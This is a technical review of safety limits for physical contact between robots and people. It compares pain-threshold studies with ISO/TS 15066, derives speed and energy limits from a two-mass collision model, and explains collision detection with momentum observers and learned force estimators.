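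In the clamping tests, an operator turned a hand crank that slowly pushed a rod against the body. The volunteer pressed a handheld switch at the first slight pain, which released the rod. In the impact tests, the researchers swung a pendulum weighing about 6 or 16 kg at up to 1.25 m/s, starting gently and raising the speed until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles beforehand. The contact surface was either a 14 mm aluminium block with rounded edges or a 30 mm foam disc.

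The next table compares the force limits in ISO/TS 15066 with the new limits that Behrens and Pliske propose. The proposed limits are the forces at which three quarters of results in the blunt tests had reached the pain threshold.

| Body point | Clamping: ISO limit (N) | Clamping: pain threshold (N) | Impact: ISO limit (N) | Impact: pain threshold (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 65 | 50 | No higher value | 70 |
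| Forehead | 130 | 100 | No higher value | 130 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 90 | 280 | 110 |
| Abdominal muscle | 110 | 60 | 220 | 80 |
| Forearm muscle | 160 | 100 | 320 | 170 |
| Back of non-dominant hand | 140 | 140 | 280 | 250 |

The old limits hold up well for the hand but not for the trunk. ISO/TS 15066 allows an impact of 220 N on the abdomen, while most volunteers reported pain by 80 N. Part of this gap is expected, because the ISO forces are meant to prevent injury and the new ones to prevent pain. But the factor of two between impact and clamping limits also looks doubtful. In these tests, the ratio of impact threshold to clamping threshold ranged from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at a finger joint. It was below two at more than half of the points, including the abdomen, where it was 1.3. These ratios are rough, since in many cases different groups did the clamping and impact tests.

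The shape of the surface matters even when the force is the same. On the deltoid, the muscle that covers the shoulder, three quarters of impact results had reached the pain threshold by 88 N with the aluminium block and by 130 N with the foam disc. Both sets of results came from the same pool of 40 people, so variation between volunteers can't explain much of the difference. A force limit is therefore incomplete without a description of the contact surface, as is any test result that a robot maker publishes.

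The pressure results are harder to interpret. The group of 11 was a control group to check that the Magdeburg team could reproduce the Mainz study with the same apparatus and metal block, but the team could not. The third quartile was 40 N/cm² on the abdomen, compared with 140 in the ISO table, and about 70 on the palm, compared with 260. The two studies roughly agreed at bony points such as the shin and the back of the hand.

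The forces at which people reported pain differed much less between the two studies than the pressures did. This suggests that the volunteers in Mainz and Magdeburg were about equally sensitive and that the teams measured or processed pressure differently. Behrens and Pliske concluded that the Mainz values do not represent people's actual pain thresholds and strongly recommended replacing them. They also cited a 2019 South Korean study with similar results. But the control group had only 11 people, and the 30 to 39 readings at most points come from repeated tests on those same people. The disagreement is a good reason to distrust the higher pressure limits on soft tissue, but the control group's numbers are too uncertain to settle what those limits should be.

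According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the new results went to the standards committees for use in the next revision. But the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 kept the 2016 limits. An engineer who follows the current standard is therefore using pressure values that a later team, using the same apparatus, advised against.

### Pain as a substitute for injury

Standards committees chose the onset of pain as the limit for several reasons. DGUV argues that where people and robots work side by side, nobody can rule out a collision even in normal operation, so the strain on the body has to be slight and tolerable. A limit that allowed bruises would be hard to defend when the same worker could be hit every week. The committees also assumed that contact too weak to cause pain would not cause injury.

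Behrens, Pliske and Piatek later tested that last assumption, which nobody had verified, on 22 volunteers at four points on the hand and arm. Over several weeks they raised the force of a pendulum until a bruise or swelling appeared, then calculated the load that would injure a quarter of people. The existing pain limits were below this load at some points but not all. The assumption is broadly right for the hand and arm, with exceptions, but hasn't been tested this way for the chest, abdomen and head.

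Others object that pain is too strict a criterion. The Robot Report, a trade publication, said the Fraunhofer tests responded to the worry that limits based on the onset of pain would make robots slow and less useful. The later results add to that worry, because most of the proposed limits for the trunk are lower than the present ones. A committee that wanted faster robots would have to accept some pain or even bruising, and would need injury data for far more of the body than four points on the hand and arm.

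Volunteer studies cannot safely test every part of the body. The doctors who advised Behrens and Pliske ruled out all tests on the neck muscle, because a blow there could affect nerves that control vital functions and cause a volunteer to lose consciousness. The researchers instead estimated the neck muscle's limit by multiplying the jaw muscle's threshold by 1.1. The onset of pain is not a cautious criterion for the neck or the eye, because a blow to either can cause serious harm without much warning.

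### People and contacts that the table leaves out

All of these studies used healthy adults. At Magdeburg, doctors examined every candidate and rejected anyone with a condition that might cause complications or distort the results, and the researchers also excluded people above working age. The evidence therefore leaves out children, most older people, pregnant women, and people with brittle bones, thin skin or blood-thinning medication. A care robot would touch many of these people. A frail person might also fall after a push well below the pain threshold, and the fall could do more damage than the contact.

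There is no experimental basis for choosing a safety factor by which to divide the adult limits. Even among healthy adults, pain thresholds vary widely. In blunt clamping tests on the abdomen, Behrens and Pliske recorded thresholds from 5 to 157 N, with a median of 36 N, though some of the lowest readings may come from people who pressed the switch too early. The 5 N limit that Lu and colleagues set for their humanoid's handshake is far below the 140 N in the ISO table but close to the lowest thresholds that the Magdeburg team measured on the palm.

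The table also omits sliding contact. A robot that washes someone's arm, or drags a gripper across it, stretches the skin sideways as well as pressing on it. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft on contact with moving machine parts in general, has a separate class for sliding contacts that combines both loads. The draft covers the body only up to the shoulders and may still change.

Pinching by multi-fingered hands is a more pressing gap, since such hands are spreading quickly. There appears to be no published limit for it. The hand pressures in the ISO table come from the Mainz tests with a single small plunger, and the hand force comes from the IFA's literature study. Several robot fingers can squeeze a person's finger from different sides, twist it or bend it backwards, and the table has no limit for twisting or bending. A low grip force is also not enough to show that a hand is safe.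 Pei lists a research hand with a fingertip force of 34 N, about a quarter of the 140 N allowed on a person's hand. But if the fingertip has an edge that touches just 0.1 cm² of skin, the pressure is 340 N/cm², above the highest clamping limit in the table.

### Setting limits for one robot

Suppose a fixed arm with a learned policy sorts tools on a workshop bench, next to healthy adult employees. This is an industrial application, so ISO 10218 applies, and the engineer can consider each contact one by one.

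The gripper could trap a hand against the bench. This is clamping, so the doubled values do not apply. If an edge of the gripper touches 0.3 cm² of skin, the lowest hand pressure in the ISO table, 190 N/cm², permits 57 N. But the hand might be palm up, and the control group's lowest value for the hand, 60 N/cm² at the base of the thumb, permits only 18 N. The engineer could avoid choosing between these values by rounding and padding the edge so that the load spreads evenly over several square centimetres. This would raise the permitted force far more than a better estimate of the pressure limit would. The force limit would then be reached first, at 140 N in the ISO table and 130 N in the blunt tests at the base of the thumb.

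The arm could also swing into somebody's abdomen. ISO/TS 15066 permits 220 N if the person can step back and 110 N if there is a wall or cupboard behind them. Since an engineer cannot verify that the policy plans around furniture, 110 N is the safer choice under the standard. An engineer who also wants to avoid pain in most people would use the later results, 80 N for a free impact and 60 N for clamping. The mass-and-spring collision model in ISO/TS 15066 then converts the chosen force into a maximum speed.

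To protect the head, the engineer restricts the arm's reach with a safety function that the policy cannot override. If someone could still lean over the bench into the arm's path, the face limit of 65 N applies to that part of the workspace, and the engineer needs to measure the contact on the finished robot.

If the same arm moves to a family kitchen, the calculation is no longer justified, because ISO 10218 does not apply there, the arm is level with a small child's face, and nobody has measured what force a child that young can tolerate. The developer could use the lowest adult thresholds, a few newtons, wherever contact is part of the task, and keep the arm still whenever a child is within reach. The developer would have to defend this as a judgement for one product, without a published limit to cite.

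## Turning a force limit into a speed or energy limit

The collision model in ISO/TS 15066 converts a contact limit into a maximum speed, which a robot can monitor with its joint encoders alone. The model also expresses the limit as energy, which a controller can calculate from the arm's speed and mass.

### Two masses and a spring

The model includes only motion along the direction of contact. The robot is an effective mass $m_R$, the body part is an effective mass $m_H$, and a spring of stiffness $k$ between them represents the soft tissue. Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit from conservation of momentum and energy.

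The robot arrives at speed $v_0$ and the body part is at rest. Since no outside force acts on the pair, their total momentum stays the same. The tissue compresses until both masses move at a common speed $v_*$:

$$m_R v_0 = (m_R + m_H)\,v_* \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R + m_H}\,v_0$$

At that instant the compression is greatest, so the force is at its peak. The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before contact. The difference is

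$$\Delta K = \tfrac12 m_R v_0^2 - \tfrac12 (m_R + m_H)\,v_*^2 = \tfrac12 \mu v_0^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

where $\mu$, the reduced mass, is always smaller than either of the two masses. If friction takes none of this energy, all of it is in the spring. A spring that pushes with force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$, so setting the force to its limit gives

$$\tfrac12 \mu v_{\max}^2 = \frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

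The original derivation by Zanella and colleagues has two slips. The last equality in their equation (2) should read $v_{\max} = \sqrt{2U/\mu}$, but the printed version omits the factor of 2 and puts the stored energy $U$ outside the square root. Speed is also inversely proportional to the square root of stiffness, rather than to stiffness as they describe it, so tissue that is four times as stiff halves the permitted speed.

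ISO/TS 15066 reaches the same formula by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not bounce apart. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call this assumption highly conservative, because most real collisions fall somewhere between a full bounce and none. Zanella and colleagues argue that the assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks at the greatest compression, before any bounce. This is correct within the model, which treats the contact as a plain spring and so leaves out energy lost before the peak. Such losses could still change the peak force, for example in tissue that resists fast compression.

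### A free hand and a trapped hand

Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 4 kg hits the back of someone's hand. The ISO body model gives the hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m. The force limits are 280 N for transient contact and 140 N for sustained contact.

If the hand is free to move away, the reduced mass is 0.52 kg and the formula gives a speed limit of 1.4 m/s. A hand lying on a table cannot recoil, so Zanella and colleagues treat it as infinitely heavy. The reduced mass then equals the robot's 4 kg, and the speed limit falls to 0.51 m/s for the transient force limit and 0.26 m/s for the sustained one.

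The table adds the head for comparison. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the ISO values for the skull and forehead as 4.4 kg, 150 N/mm and 130 N.

| Contact with a 4 kg robot | Mass in the formula (kg) | Force limit (N) | Highest speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand | 0.52 | 280 | 1.4 |
| Trapped hand, transient limit | 4 | 280 | 0.51 |
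| Trapped hand, sustained limit | 4 | 140 | 0.26 |
| Forehead, free to move | 2.1 | 130 | 0.23 |
| Forehead, head against a wall | 4 | 130 | 0.17 |

The speed limit for a free hand is safe only if nothing is behind the hand. At 1.4 m/s the robot carries 4 joules, and only about 0.5 joules compress the tissue when the hand is free to move. If the hand is against a table, all 4 joules compress the tissue, and the model predicts a peak force of 775 N.

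A robot's mass has little effect on the collision force when the hand is free to move, but a large effect when the hand is trapped. In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022) tested a conventional industrial robot weighing about 255 kg. When the target could slide, the force stayed below 280 N at speeds up to 0.6 m/s, although the target weighed 5.3 kg, much more than a hand. When the target could not move, the force at one position exceeded 500 N at speeds above 0.30 m/s, even though a touch-sensitive pad triggered a stop.

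The specification is unclear about which limit applies to a short blow on a trapped hand. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out in *ISO/TS 15066*, a paper on the specification's wording, that the specification defines the two kinds of contact partly by whether the person can recoil and partly by how long the contact lasts. A brief blow to a trapped hand fits neither definition. Svarny and colleagues use a limit of 280 N for the first half-second of contact and 140 N afterwards. On that reading, 0.51 m/s is defensible for a robot that reliably backs away within half a second. If backing away depends on a slow learned policy, 0.26 m/s is the better choice.

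### Why the speed must be safe before contact

A mass on a spring reaches its greatest compression after a quarter of an oscillation. For the trapped hand, that takes

$$t_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{\frac{m_R}{k}} = \frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{\frac{4}{75{,}000}} \approx 11.5\ \text{ms}$$

For the free hand, the reduced mass replaces $m_R$ and the force peaks after about 4 ms. Neither time depends on speed, so a slower robot hits more gently but doesn't have more time to react.

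Most learned policies cannot issue a new command within 11.5 ms. Even one that makes 55 inference passes a second needs 18 ms for each. Faster programs running below the policy can also react too late. *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* reports that software detected contact 9 to 58 ms after it began, and the motors still had to stop the robot after that. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, conclude that stopping after detecting contact from motor currents mainly reduces the later clamping force, not the first peak. The robot therefore has to be moving at a safe speed before it touches anyone.

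The formula uses the relative speed of robot and person, which the robot only partly controls. Thumm and colleagues take 1.6 m/s from an ISO standard as the highest speed at which a body part approaches the robot. A hand hitting a stationary 4 kg robot arm at that speed would produce a peak force of about 316 N, above the transient limit. No speed limit on the robot can prevent this, and Thumm and colleagues explicitly assume that people do not move into harmful contact.

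The speed limit also depends on which body part the robot might hit. If the robot cannot determine this, the safe assumption is the face, which has the lowest force limit. For a Franka arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg, Zanella and colleagues calculate speed limits of about 0.15 m/s for a face that is free to move and 0.10 m/s for one that is not. A camera system that reliably recognised hands and the space behind them could allow much higher speeds, but if it made a mistake, the robot could hit someone's face at a speed meant for a hand.

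### Estimating the robot's effective mass

ISO/TS 15066 estimates the effective mass as

$$m_R = \frac{M}{2} + m_L$$

where $M$ is the total mass of the moving parts and $m_L$ is the load. A formula by the roboticist Oussama Khatib takes the arm's posture and the direction of contact into account:

$$m_u = \left(u^{\top} J\,B^{-1} J^{\top} u\right)^{-1}$$

Here $u$ is the unit vector in the direction of contact, $J$ is the matrix relating joint speeds to the speed of the contact point, and $B$ is the inertia matrix, which relates joint accelerations to torques. The expression in brackets gives the acceleration that a push of one newton causes at the contact point. $J^{\top}$ converts the push into joint torques, $B^{-1}$ converts the torques into joint accelerations, and $J$ converts those into acceleration at the contact point. The expression is inverted because mass is force divided by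 acceleration.

The simple mass estimate is often too high, which makes the robot slower than necessary. In tests by Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues, it gave 5.5 kg for a Franka arm, while the posture-dependent formula gave 2.9 kg. Benzi and colleagues also find that it overestimates the mass in most cases.

The simple rule becomes unsafe when the true effective mass is higher than its estimate, which can happen when the arm is nearly straight. The joints then have to turn fast to move the hand even slowly along the line of the arm, so the arm carries more energy than the rule predicts from the hand's speed. For an idealised flat arm with two equal, uniform links of 4 kg each, the rule gives an effective mass of 4 kg in every posture. For a push along the line from hand to shoulder, Khatib's formula gives 2.1 kg with the elbow at a right angle, but 11.4 kg with the elbow 20 degrees from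 straight. At 0.26 m/s, the speed the simple rule allows for a trapped hand, the nearly straight arm would produce 236 N instead of 140 N.

Since a learned policy has no fixed path to check in advance, a controller has to recalculate the effective mass as the arm moves, or an engineer has to keep the arm away from nearly straight postures. The direction of contact is usually unknown too, so the calculation can use the direction with the highest effective mass. Thumm and colleagues instead use the kinetic energy of the moving links, $\tfrac12\,\dot q^{\top} B\,\dot q$, which does not depend on the direction of contact. Both calculations must include the heaviest object the policy might pick up. A 2 kg load reduces the speed limit for the trapped hand from 0.26 to 0.21 m/s.

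Thumm and colleagues also criticise a simpler rule in the final draft of the 2025 standard, which they say treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. Under the spring model, a robot moving at that speed keeps the force on a trapped hand within 140 N only if its effective mass is at most about 4.2 kg.

### Measured forces

The model is not reliable enough to approve a robot without measurements. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues ran four commercial robots into a device that imitates a trapped hand, at the speeds calculated from the model for a 280 N limit. With the simple mass estimate, the measured peak forces ranged from 228 to 427 N. The same robot could be below the limit at one position and well above it at another.

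A better, posture-dependent mass estimate did not solve the problem. With it, the model allowed the Franka arm to move at 0.55 m/s instead of 0.40 m/s, and the peak forces rose from 289 and 228 N to 413 and 347 N. The simple estimate had been too high, which had partly compensated for something else missing from the model. For the back, the model mostly overestimated the force. The team advises against using the model to estimate forces on a trapped hand.

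One thing missing is the motors, which may still be pushing during the impact. If they push with a constant force $F_m$, the peak on a trapped hand becomes

$$F = F_m + \sqrt{F_m^2 + m_R k v^2}$$

An arm with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m pushes with 50 N when its target is 5 cm ahead of the hand. At 0.26 m/s, this push raises the peak contact force from 140 to 199 N, and the robot would have to slow to 0.14 m/s to stay within 140 N. The push also continues after the arm has stopped. A speed limit therefore has to be combined with a limit on motor torque or on how far ahead of the hand the target may be.

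Measurements by Svarny and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. They integrated the force over time up to its peak and divided by the impact speed to get the mass that would have produced the blow on its own. For a UR10e arm at low speeds, this mass was as high as 60 kg, although the calculated effective mass was 12.5 kg. They suggest that a prediction also has to include the robot's dynamics and its controller's behaviour.

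The model can also be too strict. In some set-ups, a robot could move at up to four times the speed that ISO/TS 15066 prescribes and still meet the impact limit. *An extended two-mass model for clamping hazards in human-robot-collaboration* (Byner, Clever and colleagues, 2022) proposes a version for trapped body parts in which the permitted speed also depends on how sensitively the robot detects a collision. They checked it against tests on one ABB robot.

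### Contact area, padding and held tools

A smaller contact area lowers the permitted force, and the permitted speed falls in proportion. An edge that touches 0.3 cm² of the back of the hand is allowed 57 N, which limits the 4 kg robot to 0.10 m/s if the hand is trapped. Doubling the area doubles the permitted speed, until the contact reaches the force limit of 140 N.

Padding spreads the load and also absorbs energy. Svarny and colleagues add a term to the energy balance for a pad with stiffness $k_s$ that can compress by a distance $d_s$:

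$$\tfrac12 \mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k} + \tfrac12 k_s d_s^2$$

The air-filled pad had a stiffness of about 3,000 N/m and could compress by 16 mm, enough to absorb 0.38 joules. A trapped hand absorbs only 0.13 joules by the time the force reaches 140 N. In theory, the pad therefore raises the speed limit for a trapped hand from 0.26 to 0.51 m/s.

In free collisions, padding cut peak force by about 40% on the UR10e and 46% on a KUKA arm. In collisions with a fixed target, it cut the average peak by 32% on the KUKA but only 6% on the UR10e in its least restrictive safety setting. When the pad's own sensor triggered an emergency stop, the reduction on the UR10e was 56%. Reactions usually come too late, but with a soft, touch-sensitive cover the robot can start to brake while the pad is still compressing.

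When a robot picks up a tool during a task, the calculation changes because the energy limit depends on the shape that makes contact. Thumm and colleagues collected energy limits for several shapes, taking those for blunt shapes from the draft ISO standard and the rest from tests on pigs' feet. The next table gives the speeds at which a 4 kg robot carries the permitted energy, $v = \sqrt{2E/m_R}$.

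| Shape that hits the hand | Trapped: energy (J) | Trapped: speed (m/s) | Free: energy (J) | Free: speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt surface | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Wedge | 0.05 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Edge | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.43 |
| Thin sheet | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.9 | 0.67 |

For a free hand, the energy limit for contact with a blunt surface is based on the ISO limits, while the limit for a wedge is based on visible damage to dead tissue. The wedge limit is four times as high, but because the two limits rest on different kinds of evidence, this doesn't show that a wedge is safer.

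None of these shapes is as sharp as a knife. The wedge and edge both had 90-degree angles, and the sheet was 1.6 mm thick, so 0.10 m/s is not a safe speed for a robot holding a blade.

### The dispute over energy limits

Some researchers want to replace force and pressure limits with energy limits. A controller can calculate kinetic energy before contact, whereas force and pressure also depend on the body part and the contact area. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) argue for this change in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, using 1,080 collisions between a weighted pendulum and thawed pigs' feet. The pendulum struck at an angle and the foot could swing away. The lowest energies that cut or grazed the skin were 0.78 joules for the edge impactor, 1.10 for the sheet and 2.68 for the wedge. They compared these results with earlier tests and found that head-on blows did similar damage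 with less than half the energy.

Injuries were more severe at higher energies, but the measured forces showed no pattern that the team could interpret. The lack of a pattern is weak evidence against force limits, because the sensor could easily have missed the peak force. It took 300 readings a second, or one every 3.3 ms, and in the spring model a free hand reaches peak force in about 4 ms.

The true energy threshold for cuts from the edge may be lower than the reported limit, because some cuts occurred even at the lowest mass and speed tested. Injury also depends on how concentrated the energy is, and the team warns that its values apply only to similar contact surfaces. Using an energy limit therefore still requires knowing what the robot is holding.

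Zanella and colleagues object more broadly that pain does not rise in proportion to energy. A needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy, but only the needle causes sharp pain. Most older energy thresholds come from crash research, dead bodies and test dummies, and describe serious injuries such as skull fractures. They vary less between people than pain does, but provide little information about bruises or small cuts. For blunt contact, the ISO force limits remain the better starting point, with energy as a convenient way to apply them. For edges, the animal tests are more relevant than a blunt-contact pain limit, but they need confirmation on human tissue.

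Published energy limits also differ in which energy they restrict. Many controllers keep the robot's total kinetic energy below what the tissue can store. Zanella and colleagues point out that this treats every body part as trapped, which makes the robot slower than necessary when the body part is free to move. For the hand, this approach limits the robot to 0.52 joules and 0.51 m/s, whereas a free hand would allow 4 joules and 1.4 m/s. A robot that cannot reliably detect whether a hand is trapped should use the stricter limit.

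Kinetic energy also leaves out the energy stored in the controller's spring. An arm with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and a target 5 cm ahead stores 1.25 joules in that spring, more than twice its kinetic energy at 0.5 m/s. A filter that enforces an energy limit should count both.

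## Detecting contact without a sensing skin

A safe speed limits the first peak of force, but a robot that keeps pushing afterwards can still clamp someone against a table. To end the contact, the robot has to detect it, and most robots must do so with joint encoders and motor currents. The usual method compares the arm's motion with the motion its motors should have produced. If friction and modelling errors cannot account for the difference, something outside the robot is pushing on it.

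Some factory robots use a simpler version, in which an engineer records the motor torques along a fixed path and the robot stops if the torques on a later run differ from the recording by more than a set margin. Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer point out in *Robot Collisions* (2017) that this does not work for paths that software generates during operation. A learned policy generates all its paths that way, so it needs a method that works for any motion.

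### The momentum observer

Of the methods that Haddadin and colleagues compare, they recommend the momentum observer. It starts from the arm's equation of motion:

$$B(q)\,\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\,\dot q + g(q) + \tau_F = \tau_m + \tau_{\text{ext}}$$

The left side contains the joint torques needed to accelerate the arm, whose inertia matrix is $B$, balance the centrifugal and Coriolis effects in $C$, hold the arm up against gravity $g$ and overcome friction $\tau_F$. The right side contains the motor torque $\tau_m$ and the external torque $\tau_{\text{ext}}$. A contact force $F$ produces an external torque of $J^{\top}F$, with the matrix $J$ evaluated at the contact point.

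In principle, software could solve this equation for $\tau_{\text{ext}}$. But it would need the joint accelerations, and most robots measure only angles. Differentiating the angles twice amplifies the sensor noise too much for the result to be useful. The observer avoids this by tracking the generalized momentum, the joint-space counterpart of mass times velocity:

$$p = B(q)\,\dot q, \qquad \dot p = \tau_m + \tau_{\text{ext}} - \tau_F + C^{\top}\dot q - g$$

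The second equation follows from the equation of motion and contains no acceleration. The observer then computes a residual $r$ for each joint:

$$r(t) = K_O\left[\,p(t) - p(0) - \int_0^t \left(\tau_m - \hat\tau_F + C^{\top}\dot q - g + r\right)ds\right]$$

Here $\hat\tau_F$ is an estimate of friction and $K_O$ is a gain that the engineer chooses. The first two terms in the brackets give the actual change in momentum, calculated from the joint speeds. The integral gives the change that the motors, gravity and friction should have caused, plus the part that the observer has already attributed to contact. If the model of the arm is exact, differentiating gives

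$$\dot r = K_O\,(\tau_{\text{ext}} - r)$$

Each residual therefore follows the external torque on its joint with a time constant of $1/K_O$. At a gain of 50 per second, the residual takes 20 ms to reach 63% of a sudden, constant torque. The calculation itself adds almost no delay. Mamedov and Mikhel (2020), in *Practical Aspects of Model-Based Collision Detection*, measured 0.028 ms per step on an ordinary laptop.

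### Threshold and reaction

The residual is never zero, because no model of an arm is exact. To set a threshold, an engineer runs the arm without contact, records the largest residual at each joint and adds a margin. On a lightweight seven-joint arm, Haddadin and colleagues set the threshold at 5% of each joint's maximum torque and had no false alarms anywhere in the workspace. The thresholds were 9 N·m at the two joints nearest the base, 4 N·m at the next two and 1.75 N·m at the last three. The force needed to reach a threshold depends on the lever arm. For the 9 N·m threshold, it is 18 N at half a metre from the joint axis and 90 N at 10 cm.

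The pattern of residuals also shows which link the contact is on. A push on the fourth link cannot load the joints beyond it, so the last joint whose residual exceeds its threshold identifies the link. In one test, a person blocked the moving arm by hitting its fourth link with a hand. The residuals at joints 2 and 4 crossed their thresholds, which correctly identified the link, and the controller stopped the arm in about 200 ms. For a single push far enough along the arm, the software can also estimate the contact point. With a 1 kg weight at six positions on a stationary arm, the estimate was off by 0.4 to 1.2 cm. *Collision Detection, Identification, and Localization on the DLR SARA Robot* (Iskandar, Eiberger and colleagues, 2021) combines an extended momentum observer with redundant sensors for the same purpose.

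Stopping is the simplest reaction, but it can leave a person trapped. The robot can instead retreat in the direction it is being pushed, using the signs of the residuals, or soften its joints so the person can move the arm away. Haddadin and colleagues argue that the reaction belongs in the lowest control layer because contact happens so quickly. With a learned policy, that layer must also discard the rest of the current action chunk, or the arm will start pushing again as soon as the reaction ends.

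Intended contact makes unintended contact harder to detect. A robot that presses a stiff button produces the same kind of residual as one that presses a forearm, so a threshold of 18 N would interrupt many ordinary tasks. Telling the two apart requires information about the task and the surroundings. A conventional program can specify when contact is due, but a learned policy usually has no such schedule. The engineer can either accept the interruptions or raise the threshold, provided the robot still reacts at a force below the contact limit.

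### What each sensor can miss

A momentum observer can use either motor current or joint torque sensors. The best direct comparison comes from *FACTR 2* (2026), a study of force estimation on low-cost arms that also tested a Franka arm, which has joint torque sensors. During free motion, when the external torque should be zero, the Franka's own sensor-based estimate was off by an average of 0.45 N·m per joint, compared with 2.43 N·m for a momentum observer that used motor current on the same arm.

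| Signal | Main source of error | Contacts it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Motor current | Gearbox friction, which varies with speed, load and temperature | Light pushes, and most pushes close to a joint axis |
| Joint torque sensor | Errors in the modelled weight and inertia of the arm and its load | Pushes whose line of action passes through the joint axes |
| Wrist force/torque sensor | Drift, noise and errors in the weight of the tool | Anything behind the wrist, and a pinch between the gripper's jaws |

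Friction is the main weakness of using motor current to detect contact. Mamedov and Mikhel fitted a model to a UR10e, a 33.5 kg collaborative arm, and found constant friction of about 13 N·m at each of the two largest joints, which exceeds the 9 N·m threshold on the lightweight arm. Software can subtract estimated friction, but the typical error in predicted torque was still 4.16 N·m at the second joint, falling to 0.46 N·m at the last. The threshold has to exceed the largest error, not just the typical one. If it were three times the typical error, the second joint would respond to a push of about 12 N one metre away, but a push 30 cm away would have to reach about 42 N.

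Mamedov and Mikhel conclude that an accurate model of the arm matters more than the choice of observer. Manufacturers rarely publish the data needed to build one, so users have to measure it themselves. *A Virtual Sensor for Collision Detection and Distinction with Conventional Industrial Robots* applies the momentum observer to ordinary factory arms. *Disturbance Recognition and Collision Detection of Manipulator Based on Momentum Observer* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) adds a more detailed friction model to reduce false detections. A joint torque sensor avoids most of the friction problem because it sits after the gearbox, so friction in the motor and gears doesn't affect its reading.

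Wrist sensors give accurate readings at the tool and are unaffected by joint friction. Shan and colleagues note that software usually still has to remove a constant offset and the tool's weight from them.

All three signals depend on knowing what the robot is carrying. When Haddadin and colleagues attached a 2.4 kg mass without entering it in the controller, the observer estimated an external force of 23.5 N, the object's weight. That force, acting half a metre from a joint axis, is enough to exceed a 9 N·m threshold. A robot running a general-purpose policy often picks up objects of unknown weight, so its software has to estimate each load after the grasp. If someone is leaning on the gripper then, the estimate will include part of that person's weight.

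Fingers caught between two links of the arm are a particular concern because the links push on the finger with equal and opposite forces. Only the joint between them registers a torque, and the lever arm is short. With the 4 N·m threshold at the elbow of the lightweight arm, the force on a finger 3 cm from the joint axis would have to reach 133 N before the observer responded. The ISO clamping limit for the hand is 140 N, and a narrow edge would exceed the pressure limit at a much lower force.

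A robot also cannot generally use joint torques to distinguish two simultaneous contacts. If one person pushes its forearm from the left and another from the right, the torques partly cancel.

### What a delay costs

At 0.25 m/s, a detection delay of 10 ms lets the arm travel 2.5 mm. If the motors maintain that speed against a trapped hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the force reaches about 190 N. This is above the 140 N limit for sustained contact but below the 280 N limit for a short impact. Each further millisecond adds 19 N. A 4 kg arm that coasts into the hand without being driven by its motors would slow down and reach about 134 N in the same 10 ms.

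Because the observer lags, the force at detection is much higher than the force that corresponds to the threshold. The next table assumes a push half a metre from the joint axis, a threshold of 9 N·m, a perfect model and an arm that keeps moving at 0.25 m/s. Under these assumptions, the observer would detect a slowly increasing push at 18 N.

| Observer gain (per second) | Time to detection (ms) | Force at detection (N) |
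|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.1 | 171 |
| 75 | 5.4 | 101 |
| 500 | 2.3 | 44 |

In simulations by Haddadin and colleagues, the residual rose almost immediately after an impact only when the gain was at least 500. On the real arm, noise, model errors and communication delays limited the gain to between 25 and 75.

Flexible joints and links add to the delay. When the same team drove the lightweight arm into the head of a crash-test dummy at 2 m/s, the estimated torque began to rise clearly about 5 ms after the contact force did. The contact lasted only about 10 ms, too short for stopping the arm to soften the blow, so detection mainly helps against clamping.

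Engineers can make detection faster by filtering out slow changes in the residual, since most modelling errors change slowly and most impacts do not. Mamedov and Mikhel describe earlier work in which researchers used such a filter to lower the threshold by a factor of five and detect collisions in 5 to 6 ms. But the filter also removes slow, soft contacts, such as a gradual clamp. A second, unfiltered observer can run in parallel to catch those.

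### Learned substitutes for a force sensor

Three recent projects use neural networks to estimate force on robots that lack force sensors. The projects aimed to improve task performance, but a developer might be tempted to use the same estimates for safety.

*FACTR 2* keeps the subtraction used in older methods but replaces the model of the arm with a neural network. The robot first moves for ten minutes without touching anything. The network then trains on these data for about a minute, learning to predict motor torque from half a second of joint angles, joint speeds and tracking errors (the gaps between commanded and actual angles). In operation, software subtracts the prediction from the torque calculated from the motor current, and the remainder is the estimated external torque.

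On the Franka arm, the researchers recorded five minutes of data while a person pushed on the robot. The estimate differed from the arm's sensor-based value by an average of 0.55 N·m per joint, compared with 1.47 N·m for a momentum observer using motor current. The sensor-based value itself has an error of about 0.45 N·m, so the true accuracy could be somewhat better or worse. On the Piper, which costs about $2,500, the error in free motion was 0.018 N·m. The Piper has no torque sensors to provide a reference during contact, so the researchers asked people to rate the force feedback while they steered the arm by remote control.

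In the comparison of network designs, including the tracking error as an input made the estimate more accurate in free motion but less accurate during contact in most of the versions tested, though not in the one the researchers chose. A likely reason is that a position controller raises motor torque as the tracking error grows. A network trained only on free motion can learn this relationship and then treat part of a real push as normal motor torque. A hard clamp would produce tracking errors far larger than any in the training data, and *FACTR 2* does not report a test of that case.

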